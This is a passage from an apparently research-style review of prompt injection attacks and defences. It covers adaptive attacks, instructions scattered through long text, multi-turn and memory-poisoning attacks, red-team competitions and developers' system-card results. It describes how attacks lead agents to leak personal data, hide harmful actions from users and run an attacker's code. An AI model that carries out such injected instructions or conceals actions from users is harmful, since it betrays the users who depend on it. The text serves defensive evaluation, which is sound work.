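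The full version of RETA did much better, with each of the six adaptive attacks succeeding less than 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate was 2.92 per cent on one model and 3.75 per cent on the other, which would be 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts on each model if every attack ran on 40 cases. This is one of the best results for any defence under adaptive attack, and it suggests that varied training can help where fixed examples did not.

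It is still too early to call RETA robust. Attacks succeeded in three of 40 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 20 per cent. All six attacks were automated and none used the model's weights. But searches that used model weights did far more damage to Meta SecAlign than static attacks had. PISanitizer's results looked as good as RETA's until its developers devised a better attack.

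### A filter that checks the output

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran the longest attack campaigns, reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems. They tested direct injection, with the user trying to extract three secrets from the developer's instructions. In each round, an attacking program sent ten attempts to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety filters were switched off, and built on the best ones in the next round.

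After 250 attempts, most defences had leaked something, but none had leaked everything. The researchers then continued for up to 5,000 attempts. They scored each leak from 0 to 1, and the table shows how many attempts it took to get a leak scoring at least 0.9 from each defence.

| Defence | Attempts before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 490 |
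| Markers around the user's text | 840 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 2,770 |
| Output filter | None in 5,000 |

The scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. A tester who stopped after 1,000 attempts would have missed the severe leaks from two of these defences. This supports running long tests and reporting when an attack first succeeded, as well as whether it did.

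The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing pieces of the developer's instructions. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in six runs of 5,000 attempts each, three with the filter alone and three with all the defences combined. The paper gives the total as 15,000, but six runs make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, though the worst score was only 0.1.

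The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the model had disguised a secret, for example by spelling it backwards, the filter might have let it through and the scoring program might not have counted it as a leak. The attacker also used those scores to choose which attempts to develop, so they did not steer it towards disguised leaks. A fair test of the filter would need another way of recognising a secret.

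Even so, the filter has an advantage over the other defences, because nothing an attacker writes can make a text search ignore a match. It suits cases where the developer knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password. It couldn't protect the conference, because honest reviews also contain high ratings.

### What a fair test needs

These studies are much stronger evidence that a defence fails than that it works. If one attacker breaks a defence most of the time, under conditions a real attacker could meet, the defence is broken. But an attack may fail because it is weak, so testers should also run the same attack without the defence. LaunchSafe didn't do this with its adaptive attack on Progent.

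A fair test also needs more than one kind of attack. On a news summarisation task, Geng and colleagues compared their search with an older method that uses the model's weights. The older method succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign and 2 per cent against PIGuard. Their search succeeded 44 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign and 82 per cent against PIGuard. Each attack alone would have made a different defence look far better.

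Testers should run static and adaptive attacks on the same cases, with the same number of tries for both. They should also report how the defence affects clean inputs, since several of the lowest attack success rates came from systems that rejected or damaged most documents. Finally, they need a reliable way to count successes, because a model that judges whether an attack worked can be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for that reason.

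What the attacker should know is harder to decide. Studies normally assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, but the attackers in PIArena and PISmith also received the user's exact request and the surrounding document. Someone submitting a conference paper can guess both fairly well. Someone commenting on a public web page usually can't, and may have to write one injection that works for many different requests. These studies therefore probably overstate the risk from untargeted attacks, though none of them shows how much success rates would fall under those conditions.

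Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence and making new defences easy for outsiders to try. They also suggest that developers spend some time attacking their own defence by hand. Above all, a test should be an honest attempt to break the defence, since no number of failed attacks can prove it is secure.

Most of these tests used short inputs. The contexts Zhan and colleagues measured in AgentDojo never exceeded 6,152 tokens, counting the agent's whole context and not just the poisoned document. PIArena's longest set probably averages about 5,000 tokens, or 0.5 per cent of a million-token window. That estimate assumes its reported lengths aren't in tokens; if they are, the average is still only 2 per cent of the window. PIArena's long and short sets also contain different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. The adaptive test of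 MINE used matched questions at two lengths, but its longer texts averaged under 5,000 tokens.

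## Adaptive attacks that exploit long inputs and long agent runs

A longer context can make an attack harder, as it seemed to in Zhan and colleagues' small AgentDojo test. But attackers can also exploit length by scattering an instruction through a long text, misleading an agent over many steps, or planting something in its memory that takes effect many sessions later. Researchers published tests of all three methods in 2026.

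### Instructions spread through long text

*Divide and Inject* has the most direct evidence that extra text can help an attacker. The researchers tested agents built on seven models on tasks involving email, GitHub or Slack. They tested each model on 81 cases, in which the attacker wanted the agent to leak data, damage someone's reputation or delete something. The attacker controlled some of the material the agent read, but not the user's request. For each case, the attacker could run the target agent up to 129 times and see what it did, but had no access to the model's weights.

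The attack spread its instruction through a long text, and a program tuned the wording with feedback from each run. With 8,000 tokens of added text, it succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases on average. A comparable attack with an explicit instruction succeeded in only 32.8 per cent with the same number of runs and kind of feedback. Without adaptation, the spread-out attack succeeded in 5.1 per cent. This version presumably had one try per case, so some of the gap between the adaptive and non-adaptive versions comes from the extra attempts.

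The table gives success rates for the explicit attack, then for the spread-out attack with different amounts of added text.

| Model | Explicit, no added text | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 51.9% | 53.1% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 14.8% |
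| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 65.4% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 54.1% | 56.4% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The benefit of spreading out the instruction depended heavily on the model. Qwen-3.6-27B resisted explicit instructions well but followed most of the spread-out ones, while GPT-4.1 was about equally vulnerable to both. On Ministral-3-14B, another search method that kept the instruction explicit did better, with a success rate of 84 per cent. Spread-out instructions succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time at every length on GPT-5.6-Luna, the most recent of the three OpenAI models, so a newer model can resist this attack fairly well. Even on that model, the success rate was far higher than with an explicit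 instruction.

The researchers also ran a control on the four models with the largest gains, to separate the effect of spreading out the instruction from that of adding text. They retuned the attack for each combination.

| Form of the instruction | No added text | 8,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Spread out | 0% | 75.3% |

Burying an explicit instruction in extra text did not help the attacker, and the spread-out instruction never worked without that text. The researchers did not establish why, but its parts may be easier to recognise as an instruction when they are close together. Because the researchers chose the models that had shown the largest gains, the 75.3 per cent figure overstates the effect on a typical model.

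The attack's average success rate levelled off between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In Slack it rose with each increase in length, from 40.2 to 60.3 per cent, but it showed no steady rise in email or GitHub. The longest version would fill less than 2 per cent of a million-token context window, so the results can't be extended to a full one.

A case counted as a success if any of the trial runs worked. With 129 independent tries, a success rate of 0.74 per cent per try would also produce a success in about 61 per cent of cases. The result therefore doesn't show how reliably one finished text would work on a real victim, but it does support the comparison with the explicit attack, which had the same budget. When the researchers repeated both searches three times on four models, the spread-out attack succeeded far more often each time.

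The study shows a threat to piece-by-piece inspection, but none of the agents had an added defence, so it doesn't measure how well any detector would work against this attack. A detector with a 512-token limit would split 8,000 tokens into 16 pieces, most of which would contain at most part of the instruction. It might still flag some of the attacker's wording. Such detectors missed the scattered instructions in Zhou and colleagues' study, but that was a different attack.

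Checking each tool result as a whole might not be enough either. In another experiment, the researchers split the instruction across separate tool outputs and made some changes to help the agent connect the parts. The attack succeeded in 40.7 per cent of cases with 8,000 tokens of added text and 47.6 per cent with 16,000. Checking the agent's actions may work better, because the agent still has to send the data or delete the file, however the attacker hid the instruction.

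### Requests that a model has to infer

Three of the four *Divide and Inject* researchers had already tested a similar weakness in jailbreaks. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request outright, and three others required the model to infer it from incomplete pieces of information. The researchers presented each version alone and inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

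A response counted as safe if it did not fully carry out the harmful request. When the text stated the request, the average share of safe responses fell only from 100 to 95 per cent as the text grew to 64,000 tokens. When the model had to infer the request, the share was 55 per cent with no added text, 43 per cent with 16,000 tokens and 42 per cent with 64,000. Having to infer the request therefore caused most of the drop, and nearly all the effect of length appeared by 16,000 tokens.

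Individual models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of safe responses to inferred requests fell from 81 per cent with no added text to 52 per cent with 64,000 tokens of added text, while GPT-5.2's fell from 85 to 78 per cent. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking's rate rose from 44 to 60 per cent.

When the models failed, they had usually understood the text. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, harmless requests that required the same kind of inference as the harmful ones. In the hardest version, with 64,000 tokens of text, it worked out every harmless request correctly, but only 40 per cent of its responses to the harmful requests were safe. It could connect the information but often did not refuse when the result was harmful.

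With 64,000 tokens, more reasoning raised GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses to inferred requests from 12 per cent at low effort to 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at high. Extra safety training had a larger drawback for a small model based on Qwen. One method raised safe responses to inferred requests from 34 to 82 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6 to 41 per cent.

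These results carry over only partly to prompt injection. A model can refuse a request for dangerous information because of its content. But an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, so the agent has to notice that the user never asked for it. Still, both experiments suggest that a check that works on an instruction stated outright may fail on one the model has to piece together.

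### Attacks that develop over many steps

An attacker can also spread an attack over an agent's run. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The user is the attacker in two of its five attack types, and the other three are indirect. Task injection gets the agent to do something extra for the attacker, objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, and memory poisoning stores misleading information for later use.

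For task injection, the researchers compared their attack, which could use up to five rounds, with a standard one-shot injection.

| Model | One-shot attack | Attack over several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The one-shot attack was static, while the longer one adapted to the agent's behaviour, so the table does not isolate the effect of length. Jiang and colleagues therefore varied the number of rounds and the amount of tuning separately, and found that more rounds raised attack success more than further tuning did. But this attacker can watch the agent and change what the agent reads next. Someone who leaves a comment on a web page usually can't.

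Jiang and colleagues also tested two simple defences against the indirect attacks. One repeated the user's request at every round, and the other used a detector to check the text returned by tools. The next table shows the attack success rates, averaged over the same six models.

| Attack | No defence | Repeated request | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
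| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-shot attacks don't reliably stop longer ones. The detector's results were more mixed, since it stopped most task injection and objective drifting but was much less useful against memory poisoning. The comparison covers only attack success, not how many clean tool results the detector flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more vulnerable to memory poisoning, which succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time without a defence, while task injection never worked on it.

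A long run doesn't always favour the attacker. Late injections often went unread in Rashidi's study, and *SEAL* (2026) found that a simple attack through a malicious tool lost much of its effect during 20-round tasks. The researchers varied the round in which they activated the attack, from the second to the twentieth, with 20 runs for each. The attack was not adaptive, so this result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

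### Harmful requests split between turns

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of harm that builds up gradually. The harmful requests come from the user, so this isn't indirect injection. The benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, turns 365 harmful requests into conversations of two to seven turns, in which the agent uses tools such as a browser, a database or a command line.

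Splitting the requests raised the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The rate rose from 45 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 points to 51 per cent for GPT-5.2. In a separate test with 70 tasks, lengthening the conversations by inserting unrelated tasks between the original turns also raised the success rate, even though the harmful part of the conversation had not changed.

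The same researchers built a defence called ToolShield. Before using a new tool, the agent writes test cases for it, runs them in a sandbox and turns what it learns into safety guidance that stays in its context. ToolShield reduced attack success by 30 percentage points on average, and by 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the guidance, that model completed 94.1 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without it.

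LlamaFirewall, which did well on AgentDojo, reduced attack success by only about 3 points on a sample of 100 tasks. This may be because its AlignmentCheck monitor looks for departures from the user's objective, and in this test the harmful objective was the user's own. The result is therefore a poor guide to how LlamaFirewall would handle a long indirect attack.

A later defence, DART, intervenes only when the agent's internal activity suggests that the run is moving in a dangerous direction. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports average attack success on MT-AgentRisk of 84 per cent without a defence, 55 per cent with ToolShield and 25 per cent with DART. DART's utility score was slightly lower than ToolShield's, at 85 per cent against 91. DART adds at most 0.56 seconds to each monitored step, but it needs access to the model's internal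 activity, which companies that buy a model as an online service don't usually have.

### Instructions that wait in memory

Many assistants now keep information between sessions, so an injection can outlast the conversation it arrived in. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads and partly stores in its memory. In a later session, the user mentions something sensitive, such as income or a medical condition. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker.

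The attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and memory system, but has no access to the model's weights. A program tuned the email for each topic, memory system and defence, over up to 40 rounds of eight variants each. Das and colleagues then tested the finished email on new cases with different personal details. This shows how reliable one planted text would be better than counting any success during the search.

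They compared four kinds of memory. In the first, the assistant keeps a list of things to remember. The second, Mem0, uses another model to extract facts from each conversation. The third stores past conversations in chunks and retrieves the eight most relevant to each new message. The fourth keeps as much recent history as fits in the context window.

Without a defence, the attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions. The success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro was 80 to 100 per cent, depending on the memory system, and did not fall steadily as the number of sessions grew. With GPT-5-mini, it ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. Emails tuned for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70 per cent of runs with the searchable conversations, but never with Mem0. Individual figures are somewhat uncertain because reordering the harmless sessions could change the result considerably.

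Das and colleagues tested four defences, each of which restricts what the memory can store or what the assistant can do with it. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task.

| Defence | Assistant's list | Mem0 | Searchable conversations | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
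| None | 85%, 74% | 80%, 94% | 85%, 99% | 100%, 86% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10%, 76% | 5%, 89% | 5%, 75% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 0%, 54% | 5%, 66% | 5%, 71% | 0%, 57% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85%, 59% | 20%, 79% | 30%, 89% | Not applicable |
| Label entries and block sending | 0%, 51% | 0%, 65% | 0%, 71% | 0%, 57% |

The length limit was the weakest defence, since an adaptive attacker can look for a shorter text. Storing only the user's messages worked much better, but the assistant could then no longer recall most of its own advice. With the searchable conversations, its recall rate fell from 95 to 25 per cent.

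The last defence comes with a proof that it stops this attack. Once the assistant reads email, the software marks the session as untrusted, along with everything the assistant stores afterwards in that session. Retrieving an untrusted entry makes a later session untrusted too, and the software blocks outgoing email in any untrusted session. The attack can work only if the assistant retrieves the planted entry, but retrieving it blocks the email that would carry out the theft.

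This guarantee requires that the assistant never read the inbox and then send a reply without the user's intervention, which rules out much of what people want from an email assistant. The proof also assumes that the labels are complete. Das and colleagues say the proof doesn't cover an agent that moves untrusted material into an entry with a trusted label.

### Why delayed instructions are hard to trace

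Planting text in an assistant's memory can remove the signs that a defence uses to recognise it as untrusted. Das and colleagues note that stored entries return at the start of later sessions as part of the assistant's own instructions, which models tend to trust more than tool results. Spotlighting and detectors that check tool outputs may therefore never examine the planted text again. Hardening could help the attacker, because it trains models to give those trusted instructions priority.

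A provenance system works only if its labels last as long as the memory does, and by default the labels in FIDES don't. Software that rewrites and merges old facts also has to carry the restrictions over to each new version. If it labels a merged fact as the user's own, the system will trust whatever the attacker contributed to it.

Permanent labels also spread restrictions across sessions. Suppose 5 per cent of stored chunks are untrusted and the memory returns eight chunks for each message. If it chose them at random, 34 per cent of messages and 98 per cent of ten-message sessions would retrieve at least one untrusted chunk. Real searches favour particular topics, so some sessions would avoid restrictions while others would almost always face them. Deleting old untrusted entries would help, but the assistant would also lose useful information from emails and web pages.

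An action monitor that reads only the latest few steps will miss the planted email, while reading the full history of 100 sessions at 10,000 tokens each would mean processing a million tokens. But the monitor may not need to find the source of the attack. If a user asks for help with a tax return and the assistant tries to email their income to a stranger, the mismatch is visible from the request and the action alone.

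That advantage disappears if the monitor also accepts the assistant's memory as evidence of what the user wants, because a false entry could then make the email look authorised. Checking every stored preference against the user's own messages would reduce this risk, but the software would need to keep those messages separate from the rest of the memory. Das and colleagues did not test action monitors, so their results don't show how often one would catch a delayed attack.

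## Red-team competitions, developers' reports and incidents

Most of the adaptive attacks described so far came from programs written by a few researchers. Public competitions add hundreds of people with different ideas, who often find weaknesses that programs miss. This happened in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, even though human attacks counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, a requirement the automated attacks didn't have. Developers also publish their own test results when they release a model, and security researchers then try to break the finished products.

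### An email assistant with 839 attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each entry was an email that had to reach the model, get past any defence and make the assistant send a specified message to the attacker. Participants knew how the defences worked but couldn't read the assistant's replies. After each try they learned which steps had succeeded, and failed tries carried no penalty.

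The competition had four levels. At the first, the assistant summarised two emails, with the attacker's placed last. At the second, it summarised ten, with the attacker's in the middle. At the third and fourth, a search chose the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so the attacker also had to write an email the search would pick. At the fourth, the attacker had to get the assistant to send out a profit forecast from another email.

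There were four defences, plus a combination of all four. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text. Prompt Shield is a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text to detect a change of task. The fourth defence used a language model as a judge.

The main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions, and fewer than 1 per cent succeeded. The defences flagged about 183,000 submissions, of which 21,400 (12 per cent) would otherwise have worked. Of the 180,000 they did not flag, only 3,000 (1.7 per cent) worked. Detection therefore stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that would have worked without it. The figures also suggest that wording mild enough to pass a detector often fails to influence the model, as Biswas found when rewriting injections.

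The next table compares the defences. The second column gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the fourth level against GPT-4o-mini. The third gives the average number of failed tries successful teams made before their first success, across all levels. For the last two columns, the organisers reran the detectors on attacks from each phase that had made the assistant send a message.

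| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Tries before success | Detected, first phase | Detected, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not applicable | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All combined | 17% | not given | 99.8% | not given |

The judge caught 99.4 per cent of the first-phase attacks, yet about a third of the teams that faced it at the fourth level beat it. Most of the first-phase attacks had not been aimed at the judge, whereas those teams could keep rewriting theirs until one worked. The averages in the third column are rough because a few very persistent teams raised them. They also exclude teams that never succeeded, which makes a strong defence look weaker than it was.

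None of the detectors flagged a clean email in the later test, but those emails were synthetic. If they were the 300 that the organisers had used to set the thresholds, the actual false positive rate could still be about 1 per cent. Real emails also contain many instructions, and Abdelnabi and colleagues doubt that a text classifier can distinguish these from attacks.

In spring 2025 the organisers strengthened the defences and invited new attacks. Nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is among the best results for any set of defences against human attackers, though the organisers changed so many parts at once that they can't say which ones helped. The second phase had 24 combinations of level, model and defence, averaging about 3,800 submissions each. A few thousand failed attacks don't prove that a defence is secure, because two of the defences that Deep and colleagues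 tested had withstood more than 2,000 attempts before a severe leak.

### Two emails or ten

LLMail-Inject is also one of the few tests with human attackers in which the amount of text varied. Against GPT-4o-mini, teams succeeded least often at the first level, where the model read two emails instead of ten. The organisers suggest that longer contexts make attacks easier, perhaps because the model's training to prioritise some instructions over others works less well in them.

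The number of tries follows the same pattern. With the judge in place, successful teams needed an average of 677 tries at the first level and 225 at the second. But teams that started with the first level could use what they had learned at the second, which would lower the number of tries there even if length had no effect.

The attacker's email also moved from the end to the middle. In LongPIBench, injections worked about equally well in both positions, which makes position a less likely explanation, though those tests used another model. Neither level had a long context, since ten emails at 200 words each come to fewer than 3,000 tokens.

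Long inputs can make a defence look more successful than it is. Almost no attack worked on the other model in the competition, Microsoft's small Phi-3, when it was given ten emails and protected by Spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the model may have failed to process the complicated formatting over that much text. If so, it would also have been little use to the person asking for a summary.

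### Old attacks on newer models

After the competition, the organisers replayed attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 per cent on GPT-5 mini, 32 per cent on Meta SecAlign 70B and 23 per cent on GPT-5 with high reasoning. Chen and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 1.9 per cent on Meta SecAlign 70B in AgentDojo. The two tests used different tasks and selected attacks differently, so the gap isn't due to human skill alone. Still, the low rate on AgentDojo did not carry over to emails written by people.

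Later models did better against newly written attacks. The organisers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks into families and write 500 new attacks based on those families. These succeeded 18 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2 per cent on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 wrote them without feedback from the target models, so a determined attacker could expect higher rates on both.

### Hidden attacks on thirteen models

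The security company Gray Swan ran a competition on a wider range of models in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business software, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. In 32 of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no hint of it. In one of these scenarios, the agent marked an urgent email about a contract as read and left it out of the summary.

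In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2 per cent of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). Attacks on agents using business software succeeded more often (4.8 per cent) than attacks on graphical interfaces (3.1 per cent) or coding agents (2.5 per cent). The success rate stayed roughly steady throughout, so participants were still finding successful attacks when the competition closed.

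These percentages depend on what the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack several times, look at the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. They submitted 67,634 entries this way, and 12.8 per cent succeeded. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but concealed it from the user in only about half of those. An attack the user notices can still do not much less harm, because the user may find out only after the agent has sent the money.

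Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the danger from a single planted text, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but the success rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information would do better than the average. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack.

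Attacks that beat a strong model often beat weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a defence only with attacks collected from weak models will therefore find out little about how a strong model fails. Open models, including the hardened Meta SecAlign 70B, were generally more vulnerable to the reused attacks than the Claude and GPT models.

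Reused attacks can make a newer model look more secure than it is. Of the attacks reused on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16 per cent succeeded, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some had been selected because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had adapted any to Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks.

### Who turns up to attack

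A competition's results depend on who enters, and a few people can change them substantially. One participant in Gray Swan's competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names and found no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it.

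A competition's rules also affect its results. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, which would have discouraged long, scattered attacks. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), added OpenAI's o3 model near the end, after participants had had weeks to practise. The organisers warn that this may have raised the measured success rate of attacks on o3.

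Repeating a competition with new scenarios prevents developers from training on the old ones. Gray Swan had run further rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for injections against complete agent products. Such a contest tests the model together with the safeguards around it, which is closer to what users depend on than the model alone.

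### What developers publish

Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model, but they differ in how much they disclose. As VentureBeat reported, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack success by type of agent, by number of attempts and by whether extra safeguards were on. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't break them down by type of agent.

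Resistance to prompt injection in one setting may not carry over to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, and higher ones when the instructions came through tools and outside content. An average over both would have hidden the higher rates, which are the ones that concern agents.

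In one of the settings Anthropic tested, a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. An attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent of the time with them.

Newer models have improved on the tests their developers report. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's June card for a test on coding agents in which the attacker adapted and had 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result up to then on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on that benchmark.

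Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, with production safeguards off, the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. These results all predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

Cheap models have also become better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Haiku 5.5. Developers who use a small model to screen text for a larger one should benefit, because the screening model can also be hijacked.

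Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether resistance to attacks has improved, but a buyer also needs to know how often attacks still work and how hard the attacker tried. Developers choose the scenarios, the attacker and the stopping point, and they can train later models against the kinds of attack they already test. Outside benchmarks such as Gray Swan's give developers less control over the tests.

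The rates above are also not broken down by input length. Anthropic extended its tests of Opus 5.5's general conduct to longer tasks (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Similarly extending the injection tests, by placing the same attacks in 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens of ordinary text, would fill the largest gap in the published evidence.

### One attempt or two hundred

A success rate for one attempt can't be compared with a rate for many, as Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 shows. The rate was 17.8 per cent after one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would reach 79 per cent after eight. Attacks must therefore have succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and failed nearly every time in others. Estimating the single-attempt rate from the 200-attempt result, again assuming independence, gives 0.8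 per cent, less than a twentieth of the measured rate.

Dziemian and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 have the same feature. Only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants beat the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). The first figure is closer to the risk from a single text planted by an average participant, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one participant found a weakness.

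| Test | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share beaten at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan competition | 0.5% | 35% of scenarios |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gray Swan competition | 8.5% | 100% of scenarios |
| Email assistant, LLMail-Inject | under 1% | 17–60% of teams succeeded |

The last row covers all the first-phase submissions in the first column, but only the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini in the second.

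A reader therefore needs to know whether a percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41 per cent is a share of attempts, 200 attempts per scenario would give an average of 0.82 successes in each. The attacker could then have beaten anything from less than 1 per cent of the scenarios, succeeding on every attempt, to 82 per cent of them, succeeding once in each. If 0.41 per cent is instead the share of scenarios beaten at least once in 200 attempts, the model is far safer than the first reading would suggest.

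Whether the success rate for a single attempt or for repeated attempts matters more depends on how many times the attacker can try. Someone who hides a sentence in a conference paper gets one try at that reviewer, while someone who can email an assistant every day for months gets many. Attackers may also practise beforehand, which makes their first real attempt more dangerous than tests of unpractised single attempts would suggest.

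### A coding agent asked to summarise a web page

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that asking Claude Code to summarise a web page could lead the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The attack worked in up to 80 per cent of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The agent was using Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, which had become the default earlier that month. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

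This may not have been a prompt injection, though many people took it for one. Willison (2026) first described it as one, then accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The page set up circumstances in which the agent ran the code on its own while trying to complete the task. Willison called this a confused environment attack.

A detector that searches a page for instructions to the model can miss an attack that contains none, and training the model to ignore such instructions may not help either. Limits on the agent's surroundings apply however the attacker brought about the action. Willison's post includes advice to restrict the agent's outgoing connections, monitor what it does and keep passwords and keys where it can't reach them.

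The 80 per cent figure applies to one website and one configuration of one product. It can't be compared with the 0.41 per cent for Fable 5, because the models and methods differ, and Rehberger was looking for a chain of events that worked, not sampling from a fixed set of attacks. But it does show that a system can do well on its developer's injection tests and still be vulnerable to kinds of attack those tests don't include.

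In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme showed that hidden instructions in an apparently clean code repository could make Claude Code run commands that gave an attacker remote access to a developer's machine, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft had earlier published a security notice, cited by Abdelnabi and colleagues, about an email that could make its 365 Copilot assistant disclose information.

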